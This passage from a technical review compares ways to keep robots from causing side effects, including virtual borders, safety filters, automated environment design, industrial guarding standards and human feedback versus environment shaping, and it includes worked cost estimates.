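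The cameras made the work 2.2 to 2.8 times as fast. Part of the gain comes from the robot's top speed of 0.2 metres per second, since it needs at least 32 seconds to follow a 6.5-metre border round the carpet. The gain also depends on how far away the robot starts and how much of the room the cameras cover. People who want a virtual border for privacy may not want cameras, and the researchers note that privacy concerns are why homes rarely have full camera coverage.

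People specified the border successfully in 82 of the 90 runs, with the same success rate for both methods. They drew the line without trouble in all 90. The eight failures came from placing the point that indicates which side to close, particularly in the cleaning task, where the user had to forbid everything except the corner. Some users were confused about where to put the point, and others noticed their mistake only afterwards. This mistake is worse than a crooked line because it could shut the robot into the room its owner wanted it to stay out of. A display that asks the owner to confirm the closed area before the robot moves would probably catch most of these errors.

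#### What a border cannot express

A border works even if the robot has no feature for floor type, because the robot only needs to know its own location. But like a penalty learned by location, the border stays in the same place if the owner moves the rug.

A border also applies whatever the robot is doing. The owner in the rug example objects to the robot crossing the rug with a box, but the border also stops it from crossing without one, and it stops a vacuum cleaner from cleaning there. If the rug lies across the only route, the robot cannot make its delivery. A softer border might help. The 2019 study suggests that an occupancy of 75% could one day mean "avoid this area unless necessary", but it tested only complete bans.

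Drawing time grows with the length of the border, and so with the number of rugs. Sprute's (2020) doctoral dissertation describes a system that recognises parts of a scene and learns from earlier borders, which reduced interaction time to a constant. It does this partly by labelling camera images, so the robot again depends on recognising the right features.

### Rules in ordinary language

A person can say "Keep the box off the rug" faster than they can draw a border around the rug, and the rule still applies after the owner moves the rug. Unlike a border, the rule also lets the robot cross the rug without the box. To follow the rule, the robot needs a program, which can be a language model, to translate the sentence into a condition on its features, such as "never pushing and on a rug at the same time". People can describe hazards in the same way, for example by mentioning that the floor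 near the sink is wet.

A safety filter can then enforce the condition. The robot's policy proposes an action, and the filter lets it through if the action satisfies the condition. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the most similar action that does. The policy does not change, so the owner does not have to retrain the robot for every new rule.

For a moving robot, checking only whether the next position is on the rug may be too late, because a heavy box takes time to stop. Control engineers often use a control barrier function, h, which is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. Here h can be the distance from the box to the rug. At every step, the filter requires

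h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) · h(present state),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. If the box is 50 centimetres from the rug and κ is 0.2, it may come no closer than 40 centimetres in the next step, then 32, then 25.6. The box slows down as it approaches and never reaches the rug, provided that the robot can always carry out the substituted action.

#### How the filter can fail

The filter checks one step at a time, so it can keep the rug clean but leave the robot stuck beside it, because the policy keeps proposing the straight route and the filter blocks it each time. The planner also needs the rule to find a way around. Planning with the rule and then filtering the result gives some protection against mistakes in the plan, but the robot may still need more leeway than its owner allows.

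The translation can also go wrong. "Keep away from the rug" does not give a distance, so the owner or the language model has to choose one. "Off the rug" might or might not rule out holding a box above it. But the owner can check a translation more easily than a learned penalty function, because the translation is a short statement that the robot can repeat back before it starts work.

Even a correctly translated rule fails if the robot doesn't recognise the rug. Suppose the program translates 95% of rules correctly and the camera recognises 95% of the objects they refer to. If the errors are independent, only about 90% of the rules will work as intended. The barrier function's mathematical guarantee doesn't cover these errors, because it holds only if h is correct.

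A rule, like a border, covers only the harms someone thought to mention. An owner who has protected the rug may later find that the robot scratches the wall.

### Letting a program choose the changes

With environment shaping, a person has to study the robot's behaviour and pick changes to the room. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, criticise the method for requiring so much human work. Their program chooses the changes itself, using a model of what the person expects the robot to do.

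In one example, someone asks a robot to water the plants in a greenhouse. The person expects it to use a watering pail and doesn't know that it can use a hose. The robot takes the hose and splashes the hot lamps, which shatter and set the plants on fire. A program could have prevented this by removing the hose.

To find such changes, the program compares the final state the person expects with the one the robot brings about, and counts the facts that are true in only one of them. If the person expects watered plants and intact lamps, but the robot leaves watered plants and a fire, the states differ in two facts, the intact lamps and the fire.

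The person's exact plan is unknown, so the program calculates the largest and smallest differences that any pair of plans could produce. It then searches for the cheapest set of changes that brings both below chosen limits. If the largest possible difference is zero, the robot cannot surprise the person, whatever plan either of them follows.

That standard can demand more changes than necessary. Moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse would probably be enough, but the robot could still walk there and fetch it. Sikes and colleagues note that a program using only these limits would have to remove the hose completely.

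#### Surprise is not the same as harm

The method reduces the difference between what people expect and what they get, which only partly overlaps with damage. If an owner expects a dirty rug, the program has no reason to keep the rug clean. A pail left in an unexpected place counts as much as a broken lamp. The comparison also covers only the final state, although a designer can add facts that record what happened along the way.

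The program chooses the changes, but people still have to list the possible ones and give the program both the robot's model and the person's. Sikes and colleagues assume that the person's model is available, and argue that a program could learn it once and reuse it for other tasks or for people with similar expectations. That is plausible in a workplace where everyone has used the same older robot. In a private home, learning what the owner expects might take as many questions as learning what the owner dislikes.

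The experiments measured computing time and involved no people or robots. The researchers took small problems from five standard planning domains and created each "human" model by deleting five random facts from the robot's starting state. In problems about stacking blocks, their method found a suitable set of changes in about 72 to 118 seconds, compared with 387 to 454 seconds for a program that tried every combination. In problems about elevators, it took around four seconds instead of 18 to 20. The researchers also rewrote the goals so that all plans would end in the same state. This guaranteed that a solution existed, but it meant the experiments could hardly produce an accident like the one in the greenhouse, where the goal doesn't include the lamps.

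### Arranging objects so that the robot understands

*Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Tung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also uses a program to rearrange a workspace, but to prevent misunderstanding rather than damage. A person starts to steer a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot has to guess which object the person wants so that it can finish the movement. If two tea bags lie side by side, the first few centimetres of movement could be towards either.

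The robot gives each possible goal g a probability proportional to

e^(−βC(g)),

where C(g) is the length of the path so far plus the remaining distance to g, and β controls how strongly the robot favours efficient explanations. A goal that would make the person's path a detour gets a low probability. The robot guesses correctly if the true goal has a higher probability than every rival, but an unsteady hand can change the result.

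For each rival, the researchers therefore calculate

reserve = m − z√v.

Here m is the expected lead of the true goal, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and v is the variance that joystick noise adds to it. The number z depends on the total chance of error the user will accept, which the calculation divides equally among the rivals. If the total is 5% and there are three objects, each of the two rivals gets 2.5% and z is 1.96. With eight objects, each of the seven rivals gets about 0.7% and z is 2.45. The study calls the reserve "slack", but the term does not refer to giving up task performance.

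Suppose the closest rival has m = 2.2 and v = 1. The reserve is then 0.24 with three objects on the table but −0.25 with eight, even if the closest pair is no closer. The program searches for the layout with the largest worst-case reserve. If that reserve is positive, the robot identifies every goal correctly with at least 95% probability, as long as the assumptions hold. These include a fixed list of goals, a user who heads straight for one of them, and normally distributed noise that stays small enough for a linear approximation.

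#### Does the guarantee hold?

Tung and colleagues tested the method in six simulated tabletop scenes. In the five scenes with two to five objects, the best layout had a positive reserve and the robot guessed correctly every time, compared with 88% to 100% of the time for random layouts. Finding the layouts took about six to 15 minutes of computing per scene.

With eight objects, the best reserve was −0.99, so there was no guarantee. The robot's accuracy is unclear, because it rose from 25% to 54% in the study's table but from 67% to 97% in its text. The table and text also differ on speed in a scene with three objects on a desk. In the table, the better layout slowed the robot's guess from 6.9 to 9.4 seconds, but in the text it cut the time from 7.2 to 4.1 seconds.

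The simulated user moved straight towards the goal with normally distributed noise, as the proof assumes, so the tests provide little evidence about how the system would handle people who hesitate or change their minds. The researchers demonstrated the system on a real arm and plan to study users later. They could measure whether the layouts annoy people. Most of us keep the teas together, but the program separates them because the robot has trouble distinguishing similar objects in one place.

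A robot can correctly guess what its user wants and still cause side effects, such as knocking over a glass while reaching for the milk. But some harm begins with a wrong guess, as when a robot arm confidently picks up the wrong medicine. Spacing the bottles further apart could prevent that mistake.

### Guarding in industry

Factories have long kept people safe from robots by caging the robots. A cage works regardless of what the robot has learned or can recognise, but it also keeps people from working alongside the robot. Cogurcu and Maddock (2023), in *Augmented reality safety zone configurations in human-robot collaboration*, argue that close collaboration can make workers more productive and that cages often limit it. They instead used augmented reality to display virtual safety zones around a real robot arm. Such a zone shows people where not to stand but cannot physically stop them,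 so it protects them only if they heed it or the robot stops when they enter.

The international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025, has one part for the robot itself and another for the complete application and the cell around it. It builds on ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, which ranks protective measures in this order:

1. Design the hazard out, for example by removing a crushing point or limiting the robot's force.
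2. Guard against the hazards that remain, with fences or with devices that stop the machine when someone comes near.
3. Tell people about whatever risk is left, through warnings, instructions and training.

A designer cannot use a warning sign where a guard is practical. Measures that rely on people's behaviour come last because people forget and get distracted, as some of Sprute's participants did when they marked the wrong side of a border.

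The robot's own behaviour can count as protection, such as slowing down near a worker. But the system's builders have to show that the sensors and controls behind that behaviour are reliable enough for the risk. A penalty function learned from an owner's labels probably could not meet this requirement, because it takes many harmless runs to show that failures are rare.

ISO 10218 deals with workplace injuries, not household robots or dirty rugs. But if we applied the same order to the rug, removing it would come first, putting up a barrier second, and leaving a note asking the family to roll it up before each delivery last.

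## When is feedback better, and when is changing the environment better?

Under the factory's order of priorities, the owner should change the room before relying on anything the robot has learned. For milder harm, such as a dirty rug, the better method depends on the place, the robot and who has to do the work. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared feedback with environment shaping in simulation in 2021, and Saisubramanian and colleagues published a revised comparison in 2022. Shaping did better in both, but the tests favored it in several ways.

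### The two methods side by side

A program simulated the person for both shaping and feedback. For shaping, it watched the robot's trajectories and chose changes to the environment from a prepared list. For feedback, it gave up to 500 labels, approving or disapproving actions the robot took on its usual route. The robot then disabled every disapproved action and planned again. If the new plan exceeded the slack, the robot ignored all the feedback and went back to its original plan.

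| Test | Slack | Shaping, full list of changes | Shaping, limited number of changes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing | 0 | No harm after at most five trajectories | About the same, with three changes | Somewhat less harm (2021), or a failure (2022) |
| Driving, one car | 25% | No harm after ten trajectories | Less harm, with four changes | A failure |

The methods ranked in much the same order in box-pushing layouts where the robot could not avoid the harm.

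A person would have to watch more trajectories than the table suggests, because the robot shows a new set after every change. With five trajectories per set, the program tested two changes from the full list, so a person would watch three sets, or 15 trajectories. If each takes a minute, that is 15 minutes, plus the time to lay a sheet. By comparison, 500 labels at five seconds each take 42 minutes.

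### Why did the verdict on feedback change?

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested two robots that used feedback. One disabled only the exact actions that the program had labeled unacceptable, and it did about as much harm as a robot with no feedback. The other also trained a random forest on those labels and disabled the actions that the forest predicted to be harmful, and it did somewhat less harm.

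To see why exact labels were useless, suppose a 10-move route runs through the middle row of a 3 × 3 rug. The owner disapproves of the three pushes on the rug, so the robot disables them. The next-best route takes 12 moves and crosses the rug along its edge row. A robot with enough slack takes that route and dirties the rug just as much, while a robot with no slack discards the feedback and returns to the middle row.

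The 2022 article reports on only one feedback robot. That robot also trained a random forest, but Saisubramanian and colleagues say it could not mitigate the harm because its new plans exceeded the slack and its state representation was too limited. Both papers use the same grid size, penalties, slack and number of labels, so none of these explains the change in results.

The forest's features might explain why the results differ, but neither paper lists them for this test. If the forest used the robot's location, it could extend a label from one rug cell to its neighbours, which would explain the partial success in 2021. But the 2022 article compares the failure to its earlier experiments with missing features, where the forest's only feature was whether the robot was pushing the box. Such a forest makes the same prediction for every push. It predicts "safe" if three of ten labelled pushes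 are on the rug, and "harmful" if most of them are. When every push is predicted to be harmful, the robot can no longer deliver the box, so it ignores the feedback. The feedback therefore doesn't reduce the harm in either case.

The results may also have barely differed, with only the wording changing. "Somewhat less harm" and "failed to mitigate the harm" could describe the same curve.

### Was the comparison fair?

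The slack of zero put the feedback robot at a severe disadvantage in box-pushing, because it could only switch to a route as short as its original one. If the goal is straight ahead on the other side of the rug, no other route is as short, and even a robot given every penalty would cross it. If the goal is five cells across and five cells up, there are 252 shortest routes, and some of them may miss the rug. The feedback robot's performance therefore depended heavily on where the rug lay.

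Shaping avoided this problem only because the list of changes included some that need no slack, such as a protective sheet. If the list had contained only a barrier, shaping would have failed for the same reason as feedback.

Feedback had worked much better in the 2022 study's own earlier experiments, where 500 labels greatly reduced harm. The conditions there were quite different:

| | Earlier feedback experiments | Comparison with shaping |
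|---|---|---|
| Floor type in the robot's state representation | Yes | No |
| Slack in box-pushing | Enough to avoid the harm | Zero |
| Where approval labels came from | Random states across the grid | The robot's usual route |
| Use of the labels | Planner reduces the penalty as far as the slack allows | Robot avoids every disapproved action or ignores them all |

The source of the labels matters. If a robot repeats a 20-move route 25 times, it uses up 500 labels but, apart from the occasional slip, gets the same 20 answers each time and learns nothing about the cells it would cross on a detour. Anand and Saisubramanian found that feedback reduced both avoidable and unavoidable harm in four simulated worlds, where the robots had the relevant features and chose their own questions.

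#### A car that could have learned

Saisubramanian and colleagues also attribute the failure of feedback in driving to the limited state representation, which included only the car's position on the map. But potholes don't move, so with enough labels in the right places the car would still have learned where they are, though slowly.

It might even have beaten shaping. In the example of the car whose trip of 30 fast moves takes it over five potholes, shaping left a harm of 4. A car that had learned where the potholes were could slow down for those five moves alone. The trip would then have a cost of 35, within the slack limit of 37.5, and do no harm.

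The feedback car in the comparison probably failed because, as the papers describe it, it got only one round of feedback. After replanning, it might drive fast over potholes on a new street, and nobody would correct it again. In shaping, by contrast, the person rechecks the robot after every change.

#### What the shaping side knew

The program that chose the changes was given the exact penalty for every kind of harm, the exact price of every change, and a list of possible changes that someone had written in advance. The feedback program only had to label each action as harmful or not, which is much easier for a real person.

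Saisubramanian and Zilberstein argue that in many settings users can rearrange the environment much more easily than they can accurately update a robot's model. This is plausible for moving a rug, but these tests don't provide evidence about what people find easy, because a program supplied all the human input.

Shaping has an advantage regardless of these choices, because a sheet protects the rug even if every route crosses it. The simulations mainly illustrate this advantage and provide little evidence about which method is better when the robot has the right features and enough slack to use them.

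### From ten vehicles to 300

In 2021, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also compared the methods with 10 to 300 vehicles on the driving map. The vehicles were identical, but each had its own random start and destination. The value of a change was the harm it prevented across all the vehicles, minus its cost:

U(ω) = Σ [harm to vehicle i before ω − harm to vehicle i after ω] − C(ω).

Each vehicle had a slack of 25%. Both methods used 100 observed trajectories per vehicle, and feedback could also use up to 500 labels per vehicle. With fewer vehicles, feedback sometimes did about as well as shaping. As the number of vehicles grew, shaping greatly reduced the total harm. The researchers call feedback impractical at this scale because someone would have to oversee each vehicle and label its actions separately.

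For 300 vehicles, that would mean 150,000 labels, which would take 208 hours at five seconds each, or 26 eight-hour days. But identical vehicles can share labels, because a pothole that jolts one will jolt them all. The map has only 375 cells, so 150,000 labels is 400 per cell. If the direction of travel makes no difference, a person could judge fast driving once in each cell for the whole fleet in 31 minutes.

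Shaping would also take a lot of human time if a person did what the program did. Watching 30,000 trajectories (100 from each of 300 vehicles) at a minute each would take 500 hours before the person changed anything. Feedback used the same number of trajectories, so it has no advantage here, but the labels are the smaller part of what it requires. In practice, a road authority would probably look at a map of pothole complaints instead.

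The computing time was modest. With 300 vehicles, shaping took about 12.5 minutes with the full list and 8.2 minutes with a limit of four changes. With up to 100 vehicles, the limit saved hardly any time.

#### More vehicles favour permanent repairs

The formula makes repairs more attractive on busy roads, because each vehicle adds to the harm a repair prevents while the price of filling a pothole stays the same. On a rarely used road, a lower speed limit may be better.

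A lower speed limit is also feasible only if every vehicle has enough slack in its schedule to accept it. If each vehicle independently has a 95% chance of having enough, the chance that all of them do is 60% for ten vehicles and 0.6% for 100. Filling the potholes uses no slack, so one vehicle on a tight schedule cannot rule it out.

### Counting places and counting robots

People pay for a physical change once per place. They pay for feedback once per separately trained robot, which can mean once per robot model if the learned features carry over to other places. Roughly,

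cost of feedback = separately trained robots × (labelling + testing),

cost of shaping = places × (watching + work + materials).

As an illustration, compare 1,000 homes that each have one robot of the same model with one warehouse that has 300 identical robots. The figures below rest on these assumptions:

- Training takes 500 labels at five seconds each, and testing takes 299 runs at one minute each, or 5.7 hours in total.
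- If the homes share their training, each owner still answers six questions about their own preferences, which takes 30 seconds.
- Protecting a rug at home takes half an hour, including ten minutes of watching, and the sheet costs $10.
- Changing the warehouse takes 40 hours of work.
- A full cover needs no further testing.

| | Feedback shared by all robots | Feedback given to each robot separately | Changing the place |
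|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 homes | 14 hours | 5,700 hours | 500 hours and $10,000 |
| One warehouse, 300 robots | 5.7 hours | 1,700 hours | 40 hours, plus materials |

Feedback takes less human time in both settings if the robots can share what they learn, but changing the environment takes less if each robot has to learn separately. So having many robots is not in itself a reason to choose feedback, and it matters more whether one person's labels can teach all of them.

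#### The cost of the detour

These figures leave out the detour, which a robot that has learned to avoid the rug makes on every delivery.

Suppose the detour adds two moves of one second each. In the warehouse, 300 robots that each make 100 deliveries a day together lose 60,000 seconds, or nearly 17 robot-hours, every day. A home robot that makes one delivery a day loses two seconds.

Covering the warehouse floor takes about 34 hours more human work than shared feedback. If an hour of a worker's time is worth ten hours of a robot's, the cover saves enough robot time to make up for that extra work in about three weeks. In a home, making up for half an hour of human work this way would take far longer than the robot's life. A warehouse therefore suits physical changes mainly because it has so much traffic.

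#### When the training does not carry over

Shared feedback saves work only if the robot can recognise the same hazard in different places. If it fails to recognise the rug through its camera in 5% of homes, 50 of the 1,000 rugs remain unprotected. Their owners could cover them in a combined 25 hours, for $500. Adding the shared training brings the total to 39 hours, far less than covering every rug would take.

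Who can update the robot also matters. If a feature is missing, a manufacturer can add it once for all 1,000 homes, but a single owner usually cannot add it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out that changing the model after deployment requires either the knowledge of the people who built it or sending the robot back to the manufacturer.

Written safety rules are another way for a robot to reuse knowledge in different tasks and scenes. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a library of such rules. A small model picks the rules that apply to the current task and surroundings, such as a rule about moving liquids near electronics. A planner then writes a plan, and a second model, the Safety Inspector, checks it. If the plan is unsafe, the Inspector corrects the list of rules and the planner tries again. After three failed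 inspections, the robot asks a person for help.

The system also learns from the Inspector's corrections, but only after an automatic reviewer approves them. This reduces the need for human labels, but the Inspector and the reviewer could make the same mistake. If many homes shared one library, a bad rule could spread to all of them.

### Which method suits which conditions?

| Condition | Usually better | Reasons and exceptions |
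|---|---|---|
| The robot lacks the features that explain the harm | Changing the environment | The robot has nothing to learn. For a large number of identical robots, the manufacturer may do better to add the feature. |
| The harm is unavoidable | Changing the environment | Feedback can only direct the robot to the least harmful route. |
| The surroundings keep changing | Feedback | A robot that recognises rugs can avoid one that has moved. If it learned by location, it has to start again. |
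| Many robots share one place | Changing the environment | One change serves all of them and can avoid detours. If traffic is light and the robots share their training, feedback may be cheaper. |
| One robot model works in many places | Feedback | The robots can share labels, while each place needs its own physical change. |
| The user has no control over the place | Feedback | A passenger cannot repair a public road. |
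| The harm is severe | Neither on its own | Both studies exclude such harm. Redesign and physical guards should come first. |

Several conditions can apply at once, and sometimes neither method works. For example, a passenger cannot fill potholes, and a car that cannot detect them has only its location as a feature to learn from. Someone then has to add a sensor, such as the accessory that survey respondents considered buying, or the passenger has to accept a slower trip.

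When the potential harm is severe, both methods may still help as secondary measures. Feedback might reveal a hazard that the designers missed, and an owner can clear the area while the robot is out of service. But a robot that prioritizes its task over avoiding harm should not keep working while people find out how much harm their feedback prevents.

### Using both

An owner can cover the rug with a sheet today and teach the robot over the following weeks. The sheet prevents damage while the robot learns, and the owner can remove it once the robot reliably goes around the rug.

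The sheet can cause the robot to learn the wrong thing, though. While the sheet is in place, the owner has no reason to object when the robot pushes the box across. If the robot recognises rugs but not sheets, it learns that pushing a box over a rug is harmless, and it will push the box over the bare rug once the sheet is removed. Conversely, if the robot has already learned to avoid the rug, it will keep taking the detour after the owner has covered it. The owner therefore has to judge each action as if the sheet were not there, or the robot needs a feature for the sheet.

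#### Moving an object as a form of feedback

Changing the environment can also be a way of giving feedback. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay the same robot movement while a person moves the surrounding objects until the movement is acceptable. Their system, FERRET, learns from the path the person moved each object along.

Changing the environment helps because a correction to the robot changes several things at once. If someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the table, takes a longer path and bends differently. Any of these could be the reason for the correction. If the arm's movement stays the same and the person moves only the laptop, the laptop must be the reason.

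FERRET builds on the feature traces of Bobu and colleagues. In one version, the robot describes each object by its type, attributes and position relative to the robot's hand. Moving a laptop ten centimetres to the left then changes that position in the same way as moving the hand ten centimetres to the right, so the robot can learn the same feature from either movement.

In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop and only the laptop mattered. Corrections to the robot did not teach any of the models to tell the two apart, and all of them avoided the area where both objects had been. When the laptop was moved away and the cup stayed, one version learned something close to the true preference. Two other versions, which inferred the relations between objects, avoided too wide an area.

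Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet studied how other people would choose between correcting the robot and moving an object. They also specified the objects' types and attributes by hand, so a person still had to give the robot the right features.

FERRET collects the edits in extended reality, where a person can move a virtual laptop or replace an empty cup with a full one. An owner could try moving a virtual rug in the same way. If the robot's route then looked acceptable, the owner could either move the real rug or leave it in place and let the robot learn from the edit as feedback. The researchers have not tested this use.

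#### Asking about a different room

The robot can also ask better questions by imagining changes to the environment. Suppose every route through a house crosses the same rug. Any two deliveries the robot could show its owner would dirty the rug, so the owner's choice would reveal little about how much they care about keeping it clean. If the robot imagines the rug covering only half the corridor, it can ask the owner to choose between a short route over the rug and a longer one around it.

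*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. The robot keeps a range of guesses about how much the person cares about each feature. It imagines an environment, works out the best trajectory there under several of those guesses, and finds the pair of trajectories whose comparison would give it the most information. It then varies the environment, for example by changing the surface of a road or the positions of objects on a table, and asks the person to compare the most informative pair it has found.

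The researchers tested the method with ten simulated users in each of three tasks. The final correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a table and 0.906 for delivering food through streets. In all three tasks, the robot learned more slowly or ended with a less accurate reward without the imagined environments.

Twenty-five people then answered six questions per task for each of three methods. The median correlations were:

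| Task | CRED | Random trajectories in random environments | Best-guess trajectories in one environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying coffee | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivering food | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The difference between CRED and random environments was not statistically significant for the coffee task. The user study had no version of CRED without environment design, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from imagining new environments. Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, and measured the reward's accuracy instead of the damage the robot did.

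Still, six questions are far fewer than 500 labels, and nobody has to move furniture. The method is useful when the robot has the right features but its current surroundings give it no good way to ask about them. But if the rug covers every route in the real house, the robot may still have to cross it, even after learning exactly how much its owner minds.

#### Choosing the method automatically

In 2022, Saisubramanian and colleagues proposed that future systems switch between feedback and shaping depending on the robot's abilities, the type of harm and the help the person prefers to give. None of these newer systems does that or compares feedback with a physical change to the same room.

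*REALM* (2025) automates a smaller choice, selecting which form of human help to use when a robot is unsure what to do. It chooses by estimating how valuable each form would be, based on how widely the robot's possible next actions vary. A similar system could ask for a correction when one label would resolve the uncertainty, or ask the owner to move an object when no available action looked good.

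But a robot's uncertainty about what to do next is a poor signal of side effects. A robot that has no information about dirty rugs can be completely certain of its route across one, so it would never ask for help. The owner would have to notice the dirt before choosing either method.
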